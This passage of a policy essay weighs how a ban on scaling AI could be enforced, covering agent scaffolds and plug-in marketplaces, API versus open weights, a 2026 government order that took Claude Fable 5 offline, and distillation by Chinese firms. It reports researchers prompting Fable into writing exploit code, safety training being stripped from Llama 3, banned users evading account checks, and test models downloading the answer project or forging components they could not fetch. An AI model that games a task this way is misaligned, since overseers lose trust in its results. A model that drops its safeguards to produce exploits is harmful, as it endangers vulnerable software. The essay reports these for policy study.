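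A cap on inference would restrict long reasoning, but it would affect everyone who uses AI. Cloud companies could limit how much computing each customer uses per question, though customers could learn to evade the limit by splitting one question into many. Programmers and mathematicians would lose some of the most useful things current models do, and people with their own chips could ignore the limit.

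Ord raises the more fundamental objection that compute thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but a threshold that included inference would have to identify dangerous uses, because the same weights would be legal for one customer and illegal for another. As a compromise, Ord considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had the post-training needed to benefit from long reasoning. The rule would then still apply to models rather than uses, though Ord concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

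Other proposals go beyond training compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) recommends that regulators also monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms. *Beyond Training* (2026) sorts possible controls on inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. Such controls would suit supervision better than a ban, because someone would have to judge what each user was doing.

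Heavy inference helps governments in some ways. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the day it is finished. Stolen or published weights are also worth less to anyone who can't afford to run them. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments time to study them.

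That time may be short. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, as models get smaller, reason more briefly and run on better chips. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Limits on the total number of chips would still restrict how many people could use a model this way at once, but wouldn't stop a small group from using it on a few problems.

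## Plug-in tools, scripts and agent programs

Programmers can also make a model more capable by writing better software around it, called a scaffold or harness. This takes no training compute, so it doesn't count towards any compute threshold.

### How a short script turns a model into an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. It can write a command that deletes a file, but nothing happens until a program runs the command. An agent is a model combined with a program that does this repeatedly. In outline, the program is only a few lines long:

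```
history = goal + instructions
repeat:
    reply = ask_model(history)
    if reply is "finished": stop
    result = run(command in reply)
    history = history + reply + result
```

Suppose the goal is to fix a bug in an accounting program. The script sends the goal to the model, with instructions to reply with one command at a time. The model returns a command that lists the program's files. The script runs it, adds the list to the history and sends the whole history back, because the model retains nothing from earlier requests. The next commands might open a file, edit it and run a test. If the test fails, the script adds the error message to the history and sends it all back to the model for another attempt.

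*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes a real agent that works this way. Its core loop is 100 lines long, and its only tool is a command line, where programmers control a computer by typing commands. The agent can use it to search files, install software or send data over the internet. Larger scaffolds may add a long-term memory, a second request to the model to check the first answer, or a rule that a person must approve risky commands.

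The idea became popular in spring 2023, when the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT. This free program had GPT-4 write a list of tasks, carry them out with plug-ins such as a web browser, and revise the list as it went. It attracted enormous interest but achieved very little, because it kept straying from its tasks or getting stuck in loops. Someone told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, which was far beyond its abilities. Some people expected a good enough scaffold to bring GPT-4 close to human ability, while others doubted that scaffolds added much to a well-written prompt.

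Later that year, in the debate on pausing AI, David Manheim listed questions that a moratorium would have to settle, including "Should we allow arbitrary plugins?" Manheim left that question open but proposed special monitoring and human oversight for systems like AutoGPT.

### Plug-ins, connectors and skills

A plug-in connects a model to an outside service, such as a calendar or a shop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for plug-ins, so developers don't have to write a new one for every AI product. A company or hobbyist writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, the inputs each one needs and usually a plain-language description of each. The scaffold passes this list to the model. If the model calls a tool, the scaffold sends the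 request to the server and adds the result to the history.

A skill is simpler still. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes it as an instruction manual for an agent, typically a text file that explains how to do a job with the tools the agent already has. It may contain no code.

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) report the largest count of MCP servers in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They found 124,267 different servers, offering 1.33 million tools, across 17 online marketplaces. The official MCP registry had only 21,643 servers in August 2026, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026). Many listed servers don't work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a project that used AI agents to repair 64,611 servers and made only 37,288 of them testable.

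Anyone can publish a server, but well-known companies' servers account for most of the recorded downloads. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools and found that only about 5% were on official servers published by registered companies. Those servers received 45 million of the 78 million recorded downloads. Stein had download figures for only a fifth of the servers, and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the tool.

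Skills come from many small publishers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) studied 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers, and the median publisher had one listing. Xiong and Zhang report that ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent, grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills between March and June 2026.

### How much a scaffold adds

Researchers measure the effect of a scaffold by giving one model the same tasks under several scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on questions that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was the basic loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and *From Question Answering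 to Task Completion* (2026) collected results from other tests.

| Source | Test | Model | Gap between scaffolds, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | GAIA, level 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 or 28 |
| Starace | GAIA, level 2 | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 14 to 16 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.5 |
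| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 7.5 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 1.7 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 0.9 |

Starace gives two figures for Opus because a software fault spoiled some attempts. The gap is 14 points if those attempts count as failures and 28 if they are left out. The basic loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap.

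Scaffolds can affect how many hard tasks a model solves, even though *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved more than 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, so they had little room to improve. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with one scaffold and 32 with another. Kimi K3 also needed twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another.

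The smallest gap in the table, between a simple and an elaborate scaffold running the same model, matters most for enforcement. With Claude Opus 4.5, the 100-line mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8% of tasks, and a much more elaborate scaffold solved 77.6%. Replacing the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised mini-SWE-agent's score by 24 points. AutoGPT probably failed mainly because GPT-4 was too weak to use it well. A ban that removed every sophisticated scaffold would therefore do little to reduce performance on tasks like these unless it also removed the simple ones.

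### Why scaffolds are hard to recognise and remove

Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run can start by checking for large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The code for a scaffold can fit in an email, so inspectors would have to recognise it by what it does. But a scaffold sends a request, acts on the answer and saves the result, as plenty of ordinary software does. A ban on every program that acts on a model's output would also cover spam filters and customer-service systems.

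A ban limited to "autonomous" agents would be narrower, but Stein points out that autonomy depends on how the user configures the system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before risky steps, but users can turn these requests off. The same file could therefore be legal or illegal depending on the user's settings.

Code hosts and marketplaces can remove files once someone has identified them. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a copyright notice about four files that affected more than 100,000 linked copies of a project. The original stayed online without those files. GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* gives users a chance to make changes before the site disables a whole project over a copyright complaint. A criminal ban could demand faster action, but the host would still need to know what to look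 for.

Marketplaces' experience with malicious skills suggests how hard that is. ClawHub uses three automated scanners, and Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills all three had checked. In a small sample that two people reviewed by hand, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that deserved a closer look and the worst caught 22%. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that people who publish malicious skills often re-upload them under new names.

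Approving tools in advance would be difficult too, because they change. Kraishan found that 370 servers in the official registry had redirected their connections to a different host while keeping the same name. The registry doesn't record changes to the tools themselves, so a server could pass inspection and later do something different without the registry showing it.

Removing a tool may not eliminate the ability it provides. Tang and colleagues found at least one alternative for 98.5% of tools, including 18 tools for sending email through Gmail.

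### What happened when Claude Code leaked

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The leak contained about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). It did not include the model's weights, as James Ball (2026) notes in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*.

Developers copied the leaked code to GitHub within hours. Anthropic's takedown notice affected about 8,100 projects, many of which contained none of the code, and the company then narrowed the notice to one project and 96 copies. Other copies remained on GitHub. According to *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*, some also appeared on Codeberg, a German site where American takedown law does not directly apply.

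A developer used AI to translate the program into another programming language before GitHub could process the takedowns (Freire, 2026, *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*). The new version was still online two weeks later. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the developer used Codex, OpenAI's competing agent.

Copyright law is a weak test of what a ban could do, because a genuine rewrite may not infringe copyright. A ban on the scaffold itself could cover rewrites, but officials would still have to find the copies and get foreign hosts to cooperate. Six of the marketplaces that Tang and colleagues searched are Chinese, and those six carried 56% of the valid listings, including many duplicates. A treaty with China could bring these sites under the same rules, but an American ban alone couldn't.

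AI is also making tools easier to replace. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. These figures are probably too low, because they count only projects where the AI left a clear trace. An agent can also write a tool when it needs one and never publish it, so marketplaces would have nothing to remove. AI companies could train their models to refuse to write these tools, but they would then also refuse a lot of ordinary programming work.

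In the United States, publishing a scaffold might count as protected speech, as courts have held for other source code. The argument may be stronger for skills, because many are just instructions in English.

### What AI companies and banks can control

A scaffold runs on an ordinary laptop, but it needs a model to call. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. These three companies could refuse to serve a banned agent. They are also well placed to notice one, because with every request a basic script sends them the whole history, including each command and its result.

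This is a strong point of control over the most popular agents, but it doesn't cover open-weight models. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks using mini-SWE-agent, which is free, compared with 99.4% for the best commercial system. A model of that size still needs a server with AI chips, so chip controls would have some effect, but smaller models can run without one. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a scaffold for models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on a Windows computer. Models that small are far less capable today, but if they keep improving, AI companies' control over agents will weaken over the decades that a permanent ban is supposed to last.

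Banks and other services can control what an agent does beyond its owner's computer. An agent that only edits local files doesn't need their cooperation, but one that rents servers or transfers money usually does. Banks must verify their customers and can limit or block a suspicious payment without knowing what software requested it. Stein's method of tracking agents' payment tools was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities.

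These checks identify a responsible person better than they detect an agent. If an agent uses its owner's login, the bank may see nothing unusual. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most agents don't reveal by default that they are AI. Criminals can also avoid banks by using cryptocurrency wallets they control themselves.

### What the law requires of agent developers

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its duties depend on what a system is for, and they come into force in stages. A company that supplies an agent that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, the supplier must design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. The company that uses the system must keep its logs and assign someone competent to oversee it.

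The Act is much more lenient towards people who only share code. It normally requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to give the systems' makers technical information and help, but it exempts those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence.

The EU's new product liability rules make a similar distinction. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and let people claim compensation for injury or damage from a defective product without proving negligence. Free software that someone develops and shares outside a business is exempt, but a company that sells a product containing it can be liable for it.

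The United States has no general federal law on AI agents, so they fall largely under state law and older rules. Nearly every state has adopted a uniform law under which computer programs can form a binding contract that no person has reviewed. California prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The state's frontier AI act applies to developers that train very large models, so it doesn't cover someone who only writes a scaffold for another company's model.

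Courts can also apply ordinary law to what an agent says or does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Liability law already gives businesses good reasons to control their agents, although developers publish little about how they do it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products it covered. Liability has much less effect on people who are anonymous, have no money or live in a country that won't enforce a judgment against them.

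### Banning a tool or regulating its commercial use

Regulators can find a company that sells an agent and test its product. They can require the company to keep logs, limit the agent's access to accounts and get a person's approval before the agent makes large payments. If the company refuses, they can fine it or take the product off the market. They can do all this without searching private computers for scripts, and the rules raise fewer free-speech problems because they apply to what a business does with the code.

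Official servers' share of downloads suggests that regulators could also reach much of the market this way. Firms already accept some limits on agents. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

Restricting an agent's environment can work regardless of its scaffold. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs when it had internet access, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to fix. When the testers blocked every connection except the one to the model, all such attempts failed. Some models then forged software components they couldn't download, but the testers caught this by checking the finished work on a clean copy of the system. A regulator could require similar precautions for agents that handle money or medical records,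 and check that companies use them.

For commercial products, a licensing system could answer Manheim's question about plug-ins. A government could approve certain types of tool, require companies to report changes to them, and hold the seller responsible for the rest. But people outside that market could still write their own tools, and a 100-line script is enough for many tasks. To prevent even one person from running a dangerous agent, governments would have to control access to the model itself.

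## API access and published weights

Control over access to a model depends largely on how the developer released it. With API access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and every request passes through those servers. With published weights, people run their own copies, and the developer may never learn who they are.

| Aim | API access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
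| See how people use the model | The provider can log and read requests | Nobody sees what happens on a private machine |
| Identify users | Accounts, payments and identity checks | Anyone can pass on a copy anonymously |
| Refuse dangerous requests | The provider can update its filters for everyone at once | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Cut off one user | The provider can close the account | Impossible once the user has a copy |
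| Withdraw the model | Possible within hours | Websites can delete only their own copies |

The controls in the middle column work only while the weights stay secret. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model as freely as if the developer had published them.

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The fullest test of these controls so far came in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to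 exploit the flaw.

After the US government learned of the Amazon report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. Under the order, Anthropic immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. This applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but not to permanent residents. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit against the order.

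Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the shutdown also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic account, because companies had built Fable into internal tools and agents that called it automatically.

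The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. The company, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks.

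On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

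### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was shaky. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the department's export rules, which let it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm knows of no precedent for using such grounds to restrict every foreigner.

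It is also unclear whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Under US rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner in America can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access to a technology is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated the remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law was inadequate.

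The government might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to release. The Harvard essay gives a reason to doubt this, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules don't treat sharing the running version with a foreigner in America as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government could try to control:

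- The weights fit export law best, but they never left Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would mainly have locked out foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the fault.
- Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That would not obviously justify blocking all the other answers.
- Access to the running model was what the government wanted to stop, and there its authority was weakest.

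No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress could avoid much of this argument by naming API access in a scaling ban. Without such a law, a company that challenged the next order would have a reasonable chance of winning.

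### How far the order could serve as a model for a ban

A government can evidently shut off an API model worldwide in one evening, provided the company is within its reach and obeys. No open-weight model can be withdrawn this way. Officials also got Anthropic to make a fix that protected every user at once.

The order targeted foreigners but affected every user, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. This effect seems to have been much broader than intended. A rule that let only some people use a model would need identity checks in place beforehand, for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Companies could build such checks, but users would have to hand over passports or similar documents, and the checks would still miss a foreigner who borrowed an American's login.

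The order was also unusually easy to enforce against Anthropic. The company had filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June, wanted to end the dispute quickly, and complied with the order despite considering it mistaken. A company in a country outside the agreement could have ignored the letter. The order restricted access to a finished model, so it is weak evidence of whether a government could stop the next training run.

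In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability. Anthropic's tests answer at least part of that question, because Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight family, was one of the eight models that could reproduce Fable's exploit code. Turning Fable off therefore did not remove the danger if it was as serious as Sacks described, and there was little danger to remove if the code was routine, as Anthropic said.

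Officials have since relied partly on the threat of another order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, although it said this should not become the normal process. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

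The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A company can keep that ability if it serves its model only through an API, but not if it publishes the weights, because it can't control copies that others run. The bill might therefore discourage companies from publishing weights without mentioning the practice, depending on how its final text treats those copies.

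### How banned customers get back in

A company can switch a model off for everyone more easily than it can keep out one determined customer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) nonetheless accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale to train their own models. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign nearly twice as large as those three combined.

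| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks |

The first three campaigns together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's used almost 25,000 between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The traffic was surely spread less evenly than this average suggests, but a limit on each account's use would not have stopped the campaign without also annoying many ordinary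 customers.

The developers allegedly bought access from proxy services, which resell American models through large pools of accounts. When Anthropic closes one account, the service opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated customers' work. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

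Individual requests can look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as a careful data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and other details attached to the requests, and says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

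The customer checks failed, but monitoring worked fairly well afterwards. Anthropic identified four companies and caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training. By then the developers had collected millions of answers, and nobody can count the campaigns that Anthropic missed. This kind of monitoring also depends on a high volume of requests. Someone who wants help with one attack may need only a few, in which case the provider has to rely on its filters.

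A threshold on post-training compute would probably not catch the student model either. Suppose Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens each, and a developer used them to fine-tune a model with 32 billion active parameters. By the usual formula this takes:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 2.88 × 10^10 ≈ 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about an eighteenth of the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23. The job would still be legal if the exchanges were ten times as long.

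### The American advisory and China's reply

OpenAI has complained about distillation since January 2025, when it said DeepSeek might have trained a model on OpenAI's data without permission. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

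The advisory tells American providers to verify identities more strictly and to look for accounts that run day and night without the breaks a person would take, or new subscriptions that hit their usage limits almost at once. It also suggests giving suspected distillers less useful answers, or quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but legitimate customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why.

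China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges the next day. It called distillation a neutral, common technique, said American developers had used it on Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

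The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic says frontier companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects to the false accounts and to the use of its models' answers to build a rival. It is harder to establish how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the American agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", while China's foreign ministry credits the country's own technological strength.

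For a scaling ban, China's attitude toward distillation may matter more than the exact share. If Beijing signed a treaty that covered distillation, it could order Chinese companies to stop and could inspect their training data, which American providers can't do from outside. As long as Beijing regards distillation as legitimate, American companies have to block it one account at a time.

### Whether courts would enforce the terms of use

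The accused companies allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of use. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models. In principle, a provider could sue for breach of contract.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that this would achieve much. When they wrote, companies had suspended accounts, but no developer had sued for damages or for an order to enforce such terms. They think the companies had good reason to hold back, because copyright normally protects what a human author creates, so it probably covers neither a model's weights nor most of its answers. A developer may therefore own nothing it can license.

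A provider could rely on contract law instead, but Henderson and Lemley see two problems. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a laboratory that obtained the answers through a reseller might say it never agreed. American courts also sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that would recreate a copyright where federal law grants none. Laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks offer limited help. Clauses that forbid competition are probably even weaker than clauses that forbid harmful uses.

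They don't think this is entirely bad, because strong terms would let AI companies block competitors and independent safety researchers. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid. The companies' position is also awkward. Anthropic is defending itself against music publishers that accuse it of copying song lyrics to train Claude, and it argues that this was fair use.

In a letter to senators about Alibaba, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible and make it easier for American companies to share information about them. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment to blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that improperly use American models' answers. Sanctions could hurt a company like Alibaba, which has foreign investors and customers, but would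 matter much less to a small group with no business in the United States.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Model weights are hard to contain. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the copies kept spreading.

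Even a very large model is small enough to download and store at home. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in about 22 hours. Someone who has the file can keep it offline, where no search of the internet will find it.

People with the weights can also remove the safeguards. Dmitrii Volkov showed in *Badllama 3* (2024) how to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single chip. Even an H100 at full speed could perform only 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in that time, less than a fifty-thousandth of the draft treaty's post-training limit. Users can avoid separate filters like Fable's even more easily, by not running them. If a developer finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model, it can publish a corrected version, but users can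 keep the old one.

People have also made many new models by modifying open weights. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is built on Kimi K2.5, and in April 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models based on its Qwen family alone. If a ban named Qwen, its rules would have to define how much modification makes a new model, and inspectors would need some way to recognise models derived from Qwen under other names.

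Governments could still make open-weight models less convenient by ordering popular websites to delete the files, stopping cloud companies from running the models for customers, and forbidding businesses to use them. Most firms would obey, so ordinary use could fall a lot, but the people it is most important to stop would be the least affected.

Restricting chips limits the use of published weights less than it limits training. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight needs about 13 H100s to fit in memory. The draft treaty exempts 16, which would leave some memory for working with the model. At the price used earlier, 13 would cost about $400,000, so most individuals couldn't afford to run the largest open-weight models, but a small company easily could.

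### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average since 2023. In August 2025 it found that a model small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card, which costs around $2,500, could match the best models from six to twelve months earlier. These figures come from test scores, and small models often do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work, so the real lag is probably longer. But it would have to be many times longer to help much in enforcing a ban meant to last for decades.

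Control over an API is temporary if published models soon catch up. A provider that withdraws a dangerous ability may delay access to it by only months, until somebody publishes a model that has it. That delay can be useful, for example for repairing vulnerable software before attackers get the same tools, but a permanent rule can't rely on it.

American companies already use these models for more than experiments. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and other Chinese models have been gaining users in the United States, partly because they are cheap. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The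 chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. Such companies could at least tell a regulator which models they run, whereas a private user can run one on a gaming card without having to tell anyone.

### Stopping the next open-weight model

A model is much easier to control before it is trained, because training it requires a large cluster. The methods for tracking chips and checking what they compute apply whether the developer plans to sell access or publish the weights. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would therefore ban new open-weight models. Monitored companies could continue training larger models but would have to keep the weights private.

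This part of Plan A usefully complements its openness about research. If governments let everyone read about better training methods, a secret project would still need chips and time to apply them. Published weights would let it skip nearly all of that training.

A ban on publication is also necessary if the compute threshold is high. By the estimates given earlier, DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and the base of Kimi K2.5 each took between 2.8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would have prohibited all three, but under a limit of 10^25 their developers could have trained them legally and published them immediately.

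Enforcing the ban would require guarding weights as well as counting the FLOP used in training. One employee with access could copy a closed model's weights onto a portable drive and publish them, and the employer's licence conditions would then have no effect. Limiting the data that can leave a monitored building would make such a theft slower and easier to notice. Even if theft were impossible, a developer with a few unregistered chips could distil a small model from existing open weights and release it anonymously.

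None of this can reach models that people have already downloaded, and those models will get easier to run over time. If hardware costs kept falling at the rate of recent years, the hardware needed to run a trillion-parameter model would drop from $400,000 today to about $7,500 in ten years. Such a model would normally be badly out of date by then, but under a ban on scaling it might still be close to the best that anyone could legally train.

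## What happens after a violation is found: penalties, treaties and staying power

Finding a forbidden training run achieves little unless somebody stops it and punishes those responsible. A government can do both to a company on its own territory, but stopping or punishing another government is much harder.

### When a company breaks the law

Courts and regulators can reach a company's staff, bank accounts and buildings. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the government's order on Claude Fable 5, and it did. An order to halt a training run could work just as quickly once officials knew about the run. If the company refused, officials could have its electricity cut off.

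Punishment is slower. Applied Materials paid its penalty more than three years after the illegal shipments to China. Fines also have to be large to deter anyone. The Senate bill S. 2938 would fine developers at least $1 million a day, so a 100-day training run, about as long as Grok 4's, would bring a fine of at least $100 million. Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, and a rich company might gladly pay a fifth more for a lead over its competitors. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes prison terms and the loss of a licence, which are much harder to treat as a business expense.

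None of this helps if the government wants the project to succeed. A treaty therefore has to hold each state responsible for what happens on its territory. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would have each country regulate its own companies and the others check the results. MIRI's draft treaty also leaves domestic penalties to its members.

### How the MIRI draft treaty would work

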